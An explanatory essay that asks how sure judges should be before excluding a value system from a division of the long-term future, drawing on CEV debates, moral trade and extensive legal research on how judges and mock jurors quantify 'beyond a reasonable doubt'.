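# Words or Numbers: Setting the Standard for Excluding a Value System from the Long-Term Future

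## Why a shared future would need an exclusion standard

An exclusion standard is a rule about how sure the judges must be before they deny a value system a share of the long-term future. A value system here is a set of views about what is good or right that a person or group would use to direct resources. Its share is the resources, influence or territory it would control if people divided up the long-term future. No such division exists, but philosophers and AI researchers discuss it because they expect advanced technology to bring other stars and galaxies within reach, and because many of them doubt that people will ever agree on how to use those places.

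People with very different outlooks agree today that health and wealth are good. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how a world with advanced AI might go, the philosopher William MacAskill and a co-author attribute much of this agreement to health and wealth being useful for almost any goal. They expect the agreement to fade as people become able to do more. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfied preferences both want to cure diseases, but if each could create a perfect life by their own standards, the two lives would be very different.

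### Trading and dividing

People who disagree can still bargain. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defined moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to the global poor and thinks animals do not matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world has improved. Even opponents can trade. Two colleagues who were about to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control fight can instead send the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like.

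Every bargain of this kind has a default, which is what happens if the parties make no deal. A party will refuse any option it ranks below the default, so the default determines how much each side can demand. Ord also warns that a moral trade is guaranteed to be an improvement only in the view of the people who make it. Outsiders may think it makes things worse, and if there is a correct morality, it may make things worse by that standard too, though he thinks this is unlikely to happen often enough to cancel the gains.

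Forethought applies the same idea to the cosmos. Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisable human world and a small group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Such deals fail when the parties want things that are too similar. For example, if two groups each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god, they have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

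The essay *Stratified Utopia* describes a similar future, with everyday values near Earth and exotic ones in distant galaxies. It gives this outcome a probability of only about 5%, but lists ways a division might come about: a market, a war, bargaining, one AI acting on everyone's considered wishes, or an autocrat. War and autocracy settle who gets a share by force. Bargaining, or an AI acting for everyone, requires someone to decide whose values count.

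People dividing up the long-term future may have to decide in a hurry which value systems to exclude. *Carving up the future* opens with the treaty by which Spain and Portugal split the Americas. The two crowns finished negotiating within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493, without maps or agreement that he had found a new continent. They did have a rule about whose claims counted, which put any land under a Christian monarch off limits.

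### Why some would shut a value system out

The most detailed argument about whose values should count concerns coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, a goal that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for an AI far more capable than people. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would do what people alive today would want if they knew everything it knew, could weigh all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. For cases where they would still differ, Arbital cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for each view negotiate and a minority can spend its limited influence on the issue it cares about most. A small number of people who care strongly about animals could protect them this way.

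*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes a flaw in a proposal under which delegates bargain over the future on people's behalf. The delegates must bargain as if a random draw among their votes would decide the outcome, although no draw takes place. Cederborg imagines a tiny number of fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as heretics. Their delegates will vote for the worst punishment anyone can devise, since even a few votes seem to have some chance of winning. The heretics' delegates can dissuade them only by voting for a lesser punishment. That punishment could still be almost arbitrarily severe, because a sufficiently clever AI can always think of something far worse to compare it with.

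In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credited Cederborg and put figures on the problem. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If an empty future scores 0, heaven scores +1 and hell scores −100. If the parties fail to agree, a lottery makes one person dictator, with a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell. This default is worth 0.99 − 1.00, or −0.01, to the other 99% of people, which is worse than an empty universe. They would do better to let the 1% use every galaxy as they please, as long as the 1% don't make hell. With these scores, any such group larger than one person in 101 could get every galaxy this way.

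The fanatics in Cederborg's example would want the hell even if nobody offered them anything to give it up, so a ban on bluffing would not stop them. In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg points out that the wish to see heretics tortured forever recurs throughout human history. Threats are a separate danger. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who does not care about animals either way but could threaten to mistreat a great many of them to extract resources from Bob, who does. If bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, even a small share of resources spent on carrying out such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

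Neither Yudkowsky nor Cederborg concludes that the fanatics should get no share. Yudkowsky would start the bargain from some default other than a random dictator, so that the 1% still take part but lose their hold over the rest. Cederborg would have the AI ignore any preference about a particular person unless it amounts to concern for her wellbeing or she approves of its being counted, though it would still count everyone's other preferences. A third approach is to limit conduct. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario presented as a recommendation, one reader objected to handing large parts of the universe to fanatics, and another replied that the scenario has "no slavery, no torture" rules.

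There would be much less need for an exclusion standard if one of these remedies worked fully, but each has a gap. Yudkowsky's note does not name a replacement for the random dictator, and Cederborg warns that without the imaginary draw any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else. Cederborg's own rule protects the people whose wishes the AI consults, but not beings that somebody creates later inside their own share. A rule on conduct would cover those beings, but only if someone can enforce it in a distant galaxy, and only against the wrongs its drafters thought of.

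Created beings are the subject of what Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90% of people, however carefully one worked out their considered wishes, would endorse a world in which they had rights themselves but could own and hurt artificial people. Being fair to the 90% would then mean being unfair to their victims, who have no vote. Arbital's suggested answer does exclude some people, in steps:

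1. Work out what everyone would want, and let the considered wishes of those who contributed to the project approve or reject the result as a whole. They may not amend it, and the question for them is whether it is "too horrible to be allowed".
2. If they reject it, work it out again without any mind that, given unchecked power, would not care about others' welfare or bother to consult their wishes.
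3. Put the new result to the same vote, and if that fails too, shut the AI down safely.

The defence of the second step is that anyone who thinks it acceptable to act unilaterally can hardly object when others unilaterally remove them. The test for removal describes in words what disqualifies a mind but gives no probability, so whoever ran the procedure would not know how sure they had to be that a given mind met the description.

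### The case for including everyone

Yudkowsky (2004) had earlier argued against any such filter in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He held that the programmers of a powerful AI are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and that a project which favours some people's values gives everyone else a reason to fight over it. To test this, he asked what advice he would want al-Qaeda programmers to follow if they were building such an AI. He would not want them to pick out the wise by their own criteria, so he thought he should not do so either. When a correspondent suggested that a rare individual or group might have better goals than humanity at large, he replied that weighting people by wisdom and kindness "smacks of disenfranchisement", and that programmers who defined those qualities themselves would be taking over the world by proxy.

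The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that Yudkowsky considered the 2004 text obsolete almost as soon as it was published, but Arbital still gives the main reasons for including everyone. The first is fairness, including fairness to young children and to tribes that have never heard of AI. The second is that "everyone alive now" is an obvious compromise for rivals who would each prefer their own values and cannot persuade one another. The third is that a designer who can inspect the outcome and override it will be tempted to do so. If ancient Greeks had built such an AI and seen a future without glorious deaths in battle, they might have corrected it.

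The second of these is the weakest. A commenter on the Arbital page lists other ways of counting that are just as defensible, such as weighting people by present influence or counting everyone who has ever lived. With equal weights, the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs would also lose most of their influence. Counting "everyone" also requires choosing whom to include. Arbital leaves out the dead and all non-human mammals, on the ground that living people can add them later if that turns out to be right.

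A stronger reason for wide inclusion is that the judges may be wrong about what is abhorrent. Yudkowsky asked in 2004 how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000, and thought that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He guessed that if he listed ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He was making a point about humility, not reporting a measurement, but taken at face value his guess implies that a careful person's firmest moral judgements are at most 70% accurate. Forethought adds that when few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that the more people share power, the more they can gain through trade by funding things they all value.

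Still, Yudkowsky did not want to be bound to accept every outcome. He would refuse to help with some things even if humanity wanted them after full reflection, and he allowed for a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the result and could only stop it or let it proceed. In his terms, he permitted an off switch but not a steering wheel. The judge would still have to decide how bad the outcome looks and how certain to be before stopping it.

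### Two errors and a standard

A decision about whether to exclude a value system can be wrong in two ways. Wrongful exclusion means denying a share of the future to a value system that should have had one, as judges in 1800 might have done to people who saw nothing wrong with interracial marriage. Wrongful inclusion means giving a share to a value system that should have been excluded, such as one whose holders would fill their galaxies with victims. If the judges and evidence stay the same, requiring a stronger case for exclusion makes wrongful exclusion rarer and wrongful inclusion more common.

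Law has long handled this trade-off with standards of proof, which fix how convinced a judge or jury must be before finding a claim proved. In common-law countries, the standard for a criminal conviction is proof beyond a reasonable doubt. This is a verbal standard, expressed only in words. A quantified standard sets a minimum probability, such as 90%.

Verbal and numerical standards can lead to different verdicts when a judge gives the claim an intermediate probability. Suppose two judges are both 85% sure that a value system is abhorrent enough to exclude. Under a 90% rule, both must let it in. Under "beyond a reasonable doubt", each compares the 85% with a private threshold, the lowest probability at which he or she would exclude. If one threshold is 80% and the other 95%, the judges reach opposite verdicts on identical views of the evidence, and neither has broken the rule. Surveys of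 real judges find that their private thresholds vary a good deal. A stated number would remove this disagreement, but someone would have to choose it, and the choice depends on how bad it is to exclude a value system wrongly compared with admitting one wrongly.

A search found no proposal for a numerical exclusion standard for the long-term future. The proposals above rely on words or avoid excluding anybody. Evidence on how verbal and numerical standards work therefore has to come from elsewhere. Most of it comes from law, where courts have had to manage the same two errors in real cases and researchers have tested both kinds of standard on judges and mock jurors.

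The comparison with a criminal trial is imperfect. A criminal court usually has to decide whether a particular person did a particular thing. The judges of a value system would have to predict what its holders would do with great power, and then decide whether that would be abhorrent. The second question is a moral one, and its answer may not have a probability in the way a past event does. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. Courts can reopen a conviction, but a division of the cosmos might be close to permanent. *Stratified Utopia* includes the possibility that the first allocation would stay in place because of binding contracts, or because territory is easier to defend than to capture.

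## What judges mean by "beyond a reasonable doubt"

An exclusion standard could use the wording of criminal law, so that judges deny a value system a share of the future only if they find it abhorrent beyond a reasonable doubt. In four surveys since the late 1960s, American judges have stated that phrase as a probability. Their average answer has stayed between 86% and 90%, but individual answers range from 50% to 100%.

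### The four surveys

Rita Simon, a researcher at the University of Illinois, mailed a questionnaire to 1,200 state and federal judges across the country and published the results in 1969. About a third replied, according to *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (Seltzer, Canan and colleagues, 2016). Judges rated how likely it would have to be that a defendant committed the act before they would find him guilty, on a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (Simon and Mahan, 1971) then compared the judges with jurors and students. In its table, the mean answer from 347 judges was 8.9. The most common answer was 10, chosen by 106 judges, while 68 chose 9.0 and 58 chose 8.0. The lowest answer was 5.0.

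Simon also asked the judges for a threshold for each of fourteen crimes. Their mean answer rose only from 8.7 for petty larceny to 9.2 for murder, which is close to the legal doctrine that the standard should not vary with the crime. Shutting a value system out of the long-term future would be a graver act than any conviction on Simon's list, but these answers give little reason to expect that judges would raise their thresholds much for it if the rule used the same words.

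Judge Jack Weinstein of the Eastern District of New York ran a much smaller poll for *United States v. Fatico* (1978). He had to decide how convincingly prosecutors must prove, at sentencing, that Daniel Fatico belonged to the Gambino crime family, and he asked ten judges in his district to put numbers on several standards. For "beyond a reasonable doubt", one judge said 76%, one 80%, four 85%, two 90% and one 95%, while the tenth answered "Cannot Estimate Numerically". One judge put "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", which is supposed to be a lower standard, at 90%, five points above the same judge's figure for reasonable doubt.

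Weinstein thought the criminal standard should be 95% or more. Following precedent, he applied the lower standard, which he put at above 80%, and found the probability that Fatico was an active member to be at least 80%. He expected the finding to add about five years in a high-security prison. An 80% probability would have met the criminal standard as two of the polled judges understood it, but fallen well short of Weinstein's own.

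For *Burdens of Proof*, McCauliff (1982) sent every federal judge, including retired ones, a questionnaire in Weinstein's format. She received 195 completed forms, and 171 judges gave a percentage for reasonable doubt. Their mean answer was 90.28%, with none below 50% and 21 at 100%.

Those 100% answers are odd because, as Weinstein had pointed out in *Fatico*, any account of the past is an approximation, so a standard of 100% would free all the guilty. One of McCauliff's judges wrote that proof beyond a reasonable doubt must be 100% beyond a reasonable doubt. Another thought that the criminal standard and the ordinary civil standard both required 100% certainty, although the civil standard asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not. These judges seem to have been rating how fully the evidence must meet the standard, rather than how probable guilt must be.

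The mean in McCauliff's survey drops to 88.9% without the 21 answers of 100%, and the mean in Simon and Mahan's drops from 8.9 to 8.4 without the 106 answers of 10. The two surveys agree less closely without those answers.

Seltzer and colleagues collected the most recent answers between December 2007 and April 2012, from 124 judges at training conferences of the National Judicial College. Nearly everyone present filled in the form, but they call the group a convenience sample because it consists of judges who happened to attend. All but three sat on state courts. Their mean for reasonable doubt was 90.1%. Unlike Simon, Seltzer and colleagues found no difference between elected and appointed judges, and the figure did not vary with a judge's experience or type of caseload.

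| Survey | Who answered | Judges giving a figure | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Mahan | State and federal judges, by mail | 347 | 8.9 out of 10 | 10.7 points out of 100 |
| *Fatico* | Judges of one federal district | 9 | 85.7% | 5.6 points |
| McCauliff | Federal judges, by mail | 171 | 90.28% | 6.8 points |
| Seltzer and colleagues | Mostly state judges, at conferences | up to 124 | 90.1% | 7.0 points |

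The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the mean. Seltzer and colleagues calculated it for the two mail surveys from the published counts, and the figure for *Fatico* follows from the nine answers. The averages from the three larger surveys are nearly the same over forty years, but Simon and Mahan's judges disagreed more than the later ones, and 14% of them chose a figure below 80%. The surveys sampled different kinds of judges in different ways, so it is hard to tell whether judges now agree more than they used to.

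### How vague the phrase is

Critics, including Pi, Parisi and Luppi in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2019), object that the phrase is so vague that juries can reach different verdicts on identical facts. Harry Saunders argued in 2005 that defendants do not get equal protection of the law if their verdict depends on how a particular jury interprets the phrase, and that courts should therefore state the standard as a number.

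Judges agree more about "beyond a reasonable doubt" than about some other legal standards, though. Seltzer and colleagues asked the same judges about "reasonable articulable suspicion", which a police officer needs to stop someone briefly on the street. The mean answer was 42.1% and the standard deviation was 22.5 points, about three times that for reasonable doubt. Some judges put it at 10% or less, and at least one put it above 90%. For "probable cause", which police need for an arrest, the standard deviation was 16.6 points. Seltzer and colleagues observe that judges differ most over the standards that only judges apply and agree more on those that juries also apply, but they do not establish why.

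Some of the agreement comes from the scale. Answers that average 90% have only ten points of room above them, so they cannot vary as widely as answers that average 42%. Even so, judges clearly share some understanding of the phrase, since fewer than 1% of those in the 2016 article gave a figure of 70% or lower. If they applied the phrase the same way to value systems, almost none would exclude one they thought only 60% likely to be abhorrent.

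A panel judging value systems might not reach even this much agreement. Judges have all studied "beyond a reasonable doubt" and spent years applying it, but panelists would have no such experience with a newly written test such as "clearly abhorrent". One judge in McCauliff's survey left "reasonable suspicion" blank because he had never heard of it. Her results also suggest that small changes in wording can matter. The Supreme Court treats "probable cause" and "reasonable cause" as the same standard, yet the judges she surveyed gave them means of 44.52% and 40.73%.

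The agreement also looks weaker when we restate the thresholds as the risk of convicting an innocent person. A judge with a threshold of 76% will accept a risk of up to 24%, while a judge with a threshold of 95% will accept at most 5%, so the first judge's maximum is nearly five times the second's. The average risk across each judge's convictions would be lower than these maximums.

The nine answers in *Fatico* would lead to different verdicts on the same evidence. If all nine judges put the probability of guilt at 88%, the six with thresholds of 76%, 80% or 85% would convict, and the three with thresholds of 90% or 95% would acquit.

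Most of the nine have thresholds close together, so a small change in the estimate can change the result. Two of them convict at 84%, and six do at 86%. All nine reach the same verdict only when the estimate is below 76% or at least 95%.

At an estimate of 88%, most of Simon and Mahan's larger group of 347 judges would instead acquit, by 218 to 129. If one leaves out the 106 who answered 10, meaning 100%, on the ground that they were probably not stating a probability of guilt, most of the remaining judges would convict, by 129 to 112.

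For a value system, the equivalent would be nine judges who are all 88% sure that it is abhorrent enough to exclude. If they had the *Fatico* thresholds, a single judge picked at random would have a 67% chance of excluding it. Three judges picked at random would have a 77% chance of excluding it by majority vote and a 24% chance if they had to be unanimous, assuming that nobody changes their mind in discussion. Under a verbal standard, the outcome therefore depends a good deal on the choice of judges and the voting rule, and the people who draft an exclusion procedure would have to settle both carefully.

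In *Fatico*, Weinstein guessed from experience that the exact figure matters in no more than one criminal case in ten, because in the rest the defendant's guilt is either very clear or very doubtful. This is one judge's rough estimate, and it may not hold for value systems. Prosecutors drop many weak cases before trial, and defendants plead guilty in many strong ones, but nobody would have sorted the value systems in advance. Some would be easy to judge, such as one whose holders openly want to torture everyone else. Judging others would require a forecast of what people would do with a galaxy, and a careful judge might well end up between 76% and 95%. There would also be few cases, each with enormous consequences, so a disagreement in one out of ten would be harder to accept than in a busy criminal court.

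### Whether the stated figures are the real ones

All of this assumes that the judges' answers describe what they would do in court. Underwood (1977), in *Burdens of Persuasion in Criminal Cases*, suggested in a footnote that the judges in Simon's survey may instead have been reporting what they took to be correct legal doctrine. McCauliff replied that Underwood gave no reason for thinking so. She added that Simon had asked the judges about their own threshold, a jury's and another judge's, and had received almost identical answers.

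That reply does not settle much, because judges who were reciting doctrine, as Underwood suggests, would also give similar answers to all three questions. Testing her suggestion would require comparing judges' stated thresholds with their verdicts in cases where their estimate of the probability of guilt is known. None of the four surveys did this.

Asking directly may also be a poor way to measure a threshold. *On measuring quantitative interpretations of reasonable doubt* (Dhami, 2008) compared three methods. One asked people for a number, as the surveys of judges did. Another used decision theory to derive a threshold from how good or bad a person considers each possible outcome of a trial. The third, the membership function method, treated "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a fuzzy category and measured how well different probabilities fit it. The methods gave significantly different thresholds,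 and a person with a high threshold by one method was no more likely to have a high one by another, though all three predicted verdicts equally well.

Dhami suggested that the methods may capture different aspects of reasonable doubt. If so, a judge who answers "90%" on a survey is reporting something real, but it may not be the probability at which that judge switches from acquitting to convicting. Dhami also found that the phrase covered a range of probabilities for a single person. The nine-judge example simplifies this by giving every judge one sharp threshold. A judge whose range runs from 80% to 92% might convict at 88% on one day and acquit at 88% the next.

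The surveys also leave some judges out. About two-thirds of the judges Simon wrote to did not reply. Twenty-one judges wrote to McCauliff just to decline, and others sent letters objecting to percentages instead of completing the form. The judges who gave numbers were probably more comfortable with them than judges in general, so judges' views may vary more than the tables suggest.

All four surveys also polled Americans, and the last finished in 2012. Some evidence on judges elsewhere comes from Norway, where Svein Magnussen and three colleagues gave people hypothetical trials. The Norwegian psychology journal Psykologtidsskriftet reported that most of the lay participants and police officers would convict at a probability of around 0.6. Group discussion raised their threshold towards that of trial judges in the same exercise. So the high figures in the American surveys may partly reflect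 legal training, and a panel of philosophers, politicians or ordinary citizens ruling on value systems might read the same phrase more loosely. The experiments on jurors in the next section bear on this more directly.

### When a court used the numbers

Judges rarely have to compare a number with "beyond a reasonable doubt" in a real case, but the District of Columbia Court of Appeals did in *In re As.H.* (2004). One night in August 1998, three or more young men knocked a woman down, threatened her with a piece of wood shaped like a rifle and stole her purse. Later that night the police showed her a group of young men they had detained, and she was completely certain that none of them had robbed her. Almost a month later, a detective showed her nine photographs and asked how sure she was, on a scale of one to ten. She rated two of them six and two others "seven or eight", including one of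 As.H., who was sixteen at trial.

At trial she identified him again and repeated the same rating. There was no other evidence against him. The trial judge found him guilty, but the appeals court reversed two to one. Judge Schwelb, writing for the majority, took "seven or eight" to mean a 20% to 30% possibility that As.H. was innocent, and held that this was a reasonable doubt as a matter of law. He also listed the conditions that weakened the identification: darkness, stress, the delay, and a white witness identifying a black stranger.

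Schwelb cited Simon's survey and the *Fatico* poll to support the point about certainty. From the survey he concluded that "very few judges, if any" would have thought 80% enough for a conviction, and that all of them would have rejected 70%. The original table supports neither statement. Of the 347 judges, 108 (31%) named a threshold of 8.0 or lower and so would have convicted at 80%, and 27 (8%) named 7.0 or lower and so would have convicted at 70%. If the witness's rating is read as 75%, 50 judges (14%) would have found it sufficient.

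Schwelb quoted a legal treatise instead of working from the table. The treatise quoted Underwood's summary, in which almost a third of the judges put the standard at 100%, another third at 90% or 95%, and most of the rest at 80% or 85%. The summary is accurate but doesn't mention the 50 judges who went below 80%. Even so, Schwelb should have seen from it that some judges do regard 80% as sufficient. He also called the respondents judges "in Chicago", although Simon had sampled the whole country. He may have been misled by Underwood's remark that Simon once worked with the Chicago Jury Project.

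Others have described the same group of judges differently. McCauliff placed about a third of them at "more than 80%". The District's lawyers, defending the finding of guilt, told the court that about a third had said 80% to 85%. Schwelb criticised the lawyers for leaving out the two-thirds who gave higher figures. Seltzer and colleagues wrote that the final third had said 80%. In the table, 50 judges (14%) chose a figure below 8.0, 58 (17%) chose 8.0, and 21 (6%) chose 8.5.

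Schwelb read *Fatico* correctly. At most two of its nine judges, those who set the standard at 76% and at 80%, would have convicted on an 80% probability. If he had read Simon's table correctly too, he would still have had a majority, since 69% of the judges in it wanted more than 80%. But a sizeable minority would have differed, and that makes the figures an awkward basis for ruling that no reasonable judge could have convicted.

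The argument has a further gap, because the surveys asked judges for a threshold, but the witness had described her confidence in recognising a face, and the trial judge still had to form his own estimate from it. Even with no other evidence, his estimate could reasonably have been higher than her confidence, since he had watched her testify and knew that she had firmly rejected the wrong suspects on the night of the robbery. It could also have been lower, because even very confident witnesses make mistakes, as the majority itself noted.

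Judge Farrell dissented, calling the effort to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". He wrote that two equally convinced people may choose different numbers, and that one person may choose different numbers from one moment to the next. This witness had described her "seven or eight" as "very certain", and she may have kept nine and ten for absolute certainty, which the law does not require. He added that another five points would have put her well within the range the judges gave in *Fatico*, and he did not think a verdict should depend on so small a difference.

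Farrell's objection is strongest against numbers that people produce on request, without practice or feedback on their accuracy. It is weaker against the majority's narrower position, because a court can recognise that a figure is too low without saying exactly where the line lies. The majority agreed with him, in a footnote, that nobody can readily put a figure on reasonable doubt, but held that a sole witness who is only seven or eight out of ten sure falls short. A New York court reached a similar result in 1994, when it set aside a conviction that rested on a witness who was "only 80%" certain.

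A panel with a verbal exclusion standard could face the same problem as soon as it called an expert. Suppose a historian of some movement testified that she was "seven or eight out of ten" sure its followers would mistreat the beings they created. The panel would have to decide whether she meant a probability or just a strong opinion, and whether its own estimate could be higher than hers. It would then have to decide whether the result met a standard that contains no number, and the judges in *As.H.* split on that question.

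## How verbal and numerical definitions change verdicts

A mock trial lets researchers change the standard of proof while holding the evidence fixed. Every volunteer reads or hears the same case but is randomly assigned an instruction on the standard, so a consistent difference in verdicts must come from the instructions. Researchers use volunteers because no court would let them vary the standard in a real trial.

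Kagehiro and Stanton ran the classic comparison in 1985. Their mock jurors decided whether a plaintiff had proved a claim under one of three standards. From least to most strict, these were preponderance of the evidence (the ordinary civil standard), clear and convincing evidence, and beyond a reasonable doubt. Some jurors received a legal definition in words, and others a figure of 51%, 71% or 91%. Verdicts for the plaintiff should become rarer as the standard gets stricter. They did with the figures, but rewording the legal definitions did not shift verdicts as intended.

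In *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, Kagehiro (1990) reviewed this research and attributed the difference to the scale. Jurors know that percentages run from 0 to 100, so they can see how much proof "71%" is, whereas "clear and convincing" has no such reference points. The result shows that jurors respond to a number in the right direction, but not that a juror given a 91% rule convicts at exactly 91%.

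Michael Cicchini, a criminal defence lawyer, described a similar problem with verbal standards on his blog, The Legal Watchdog (2018). In his study, mock jurors given "reasonable doubt" without a definition did not convict at a significantly different rate from those given either of the two lower standards.

A much larger experiment points the other way. In *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025) gave 5,468 people online a one-paragraph scenario each and asked for a yes-or-no decision. In the legal scenarios, investigators had linked the evidence to a suspect with a stated probability between 20% and 100%. Participants received the criminal standard (beyond a reasonable doubt), the civil standard (preponderance of the evidence) or no standard. The researchers estimated each group's threshold as the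 strength of evidence at which half the group said yes. It was 82.55% for the criminal standard, 60.74% for the civil standard and 55.14% with no standard.

Both verbal standards therefore made people more demanding, the criminal standard much more so. But these participants read the strength of the evidence as a percentage, which jurors rarely do, and this may have helped them tell the standards apart.

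### Which words raise the threshold

*Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* (Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, 2015) summarises a 1976 study in which Norbert Kerr and colleagues used a simulated rape trial to compare some of the ways courts can define reasonable doubt. Mock jurors who were told that a reasonable doubt is "any doubt" set a significantly higher threshold for conviction than those who were told that it is a "substantial doubt" or were given no definition.

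Horowitz and Kirkpatrick (1996) recruited 480 adults eligible for jury service and divided them into 80 six-person juries. Each jury heard an audiotape of actors performing a murder trial. Half heard a version with strong evidence of guilt, and half heard a version with weak evidence. Within each half, five groups of eight juries each received a different instruction. Contarino (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, puts the evidence at about 85% certainty of guilt in the strong version and 50% in the weak one. Jurors stated the lowest probability at which they would convict, once before deliberating and once after.

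| Instruction on proof beyond a reasonable doubt | Mean threshold | Standard deviation | Rough share of jurors who would convict at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves you "firmly convinced" of guilt | 75.94% | 10.29 points | 28% |
| Leaves you without a "real doubt" | 66.97% | 12.02 points | 60% |
| No definition | 59.25% | 9.52 points | 87% |
| You do not "waver or vacillate" | 58.06% | 8.56 points | 92% |
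| "Abiding conviction, to a moral certainty" | 57.72% | 7.69 points | 94% |

The means and standard deviations are Contarino's averages across both versions of the trial and both rounds of answers. The last column assumes that individual thresholds follow a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, so it is only a guide. On that assumption, if every juror thought the defendant 70% likely to be guilty, about a quarter would convict under the "firmly convinced" wording and nearly all would under "moral certainty".

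The "firmly convinced" juries also tended to reach verdicts that fit the evidence in both versions of the trial, and they spent more of their discussion on the evidence and less on side issues. But when Koch and Devine (1999) had 237 students decide a murder case in small mock juries, "firmly convinced" led to more guilty verdicts than no definition did. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the phrase reliably makes jurors stricter.

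Dhami and colleagues tested two definitions that 15 American states use between them. Ohio's describes proof that would make an ordinary person willing to act in the most important of their own affairs. Pennsylvania's describes a doubt that would make a careful person hesitate before acting in an important matter. The researchers paid 200 people at a British pharmaceutical company £10 each and gave each group of 50 one of four wordings: shortened versions of the two real definitions, and two artificial ones that swapped "proof" and "doubt". Participants only stated a percentage, without considering a case or giving a verdict.

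The mean answer was 89.10% for proof that makes a person willing to act and 39.90% for doubt that makes a person hesitate. The artificial versions, which swapped these pairings, averaged 65.60% for proof that makes a person hesitate and 34.70% for doubt that makes a person willing to act. Dhami and colleagues concluded that the word "doubt" lowers the threshold and that courts should perhaps avoid it when defining the standard.

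The 39.90% may not be a conviction threshold, because the two groups answered different questions. The first group said how much proof would make them willing to convict, and the second said how much doubt would make them hesitate. Someone who starts to hesitate at 40% doubt is still 60% sure of guilt. If everyone in the second group answered that way, their mean threshold was about 60%, and the gap between the two definitions shrinks from 49 points to 29. The second group's answers also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 28 points against 8, so people may have understood the question in different ways. The experiment is good evidence that the definition based on doubt confuses people, but weaker evidence on how many extra convictions it would cause.

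Adding one sentence to a jury instruction can change verdicts. In an earlier experiment, mock jurors given a proper reasonable-doubt instruction convicted 16% of the time, while those also told "not to search for doubt" but "to search for the truth" convicted 29% of the time. *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts* (Cicchini and White, 2017) reports a replication that found the same pattern.

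Colorado's 2023 model instruction refers to a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. According to *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception*, people who read it were more confident of guilt than people who read the same text without that statement. Over a third thought the statement put some of the burden of proof on the defence.

Other changes of wording seem to have no effect. In *An Experimental Exploration of Reasonable Doubt* (2022), Ralston, Aimone and colleagues found that jurors behaved similarly whether they were given Wisconsin's definition, West Virginia's markedly different one, or none. The researchers suggest that people arrive with their own idea of reasonable doubt and keep it whatever the judge tells them.

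### How the Supreme Court judged the same phrases

American courts have mostly assessed such phrases by reading them closely. In *Cage v. Louisiana* (1990), the trial judge had told jurors that a reasonable doubt must give rise to "a grave uncertainty", that it is "an actual substantial doubt", and that they needed "a moral certainty" to convict. The Supreme Court held that this instruction violated the defendant's right to due process. If only a grave or substantial doubt counts, a juror with a moderate doubt has to convict, so a stricter definition of doubt weakens the standard of proof. The Court also worried that jurors might convict on "moral certainty" rather than certainty based on evidence.

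In *Victor v. Nebraska* (1994), the Court considered two murder cases in which jurors had heard some of the same phrases, and upheld both convictions. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1994), writing for the Court, noted that Victor's trial judge had contrasted an "actual and substantial doubt" with "fanciful conjecture", so "substantial" meant real, not large. The judge had also described a reasonable doubt as one that would make a prudent person hesitate to act, a definition the Court had often approved.

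The other defendant, Sandoval, objected to "an abiding conviction, to a moral certainty". The wording came from a Massachusetts judge's 1850 instruction, when "moral certainty" meant the highest certainty possible about facts, as opposed to mathematics. O'Connor accepted that modern jurors might take "moral certainty" to mean something weaker, or a strong feeling not based on evidence. But she held that the rest of the instructions prevented this, because they required an "abiding conviction" and told jurors to decide on the evidence. She added that the Court did not condone the phrase "moral certainty".

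By 1994 the legal test had also become harder for defendants to meet. In *Cage* the Court had asked whether a reasonable juror could have misunderstood the instruction, but in *Victor* it asked whether there was a reasonable likelihood that the jury had done so. That depends on how people understand words, and the experiments give some reason to doubt the Court's answer. "Abiding conviction, to a moral certainty" produced the lowest mean threshold of Horowitz and Kirkpatrick's five instructions, slightly below that for no definition. The "hesitate to act" wording also produced lower thresholds than "willing to act" in the study by Dhami and colleagues, though the size of the gap is unclear. Neither experiment used the full instructions that Victor's and Sandoval's jurors heard, so they cannot show that those juries convicted on too little proof.

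### The gap between judges and lay people

Contarino argues that jurors apply a much weaker standard than judges, whose average answer in surveys is about 90%. According to the note's abstract, jurors given no definition find the burden "almost half as strong" as judges do, but the figures show a smaller gap. Horowitz and Kirkpatrick's jurors without a definition averaged 59.25%, about two-thirds of 90%. The gap is proportionally larger when measured as the risk of convicting an innocent person, which is up to 41% for a juror at that average and up to 10% for a judge at 90%.

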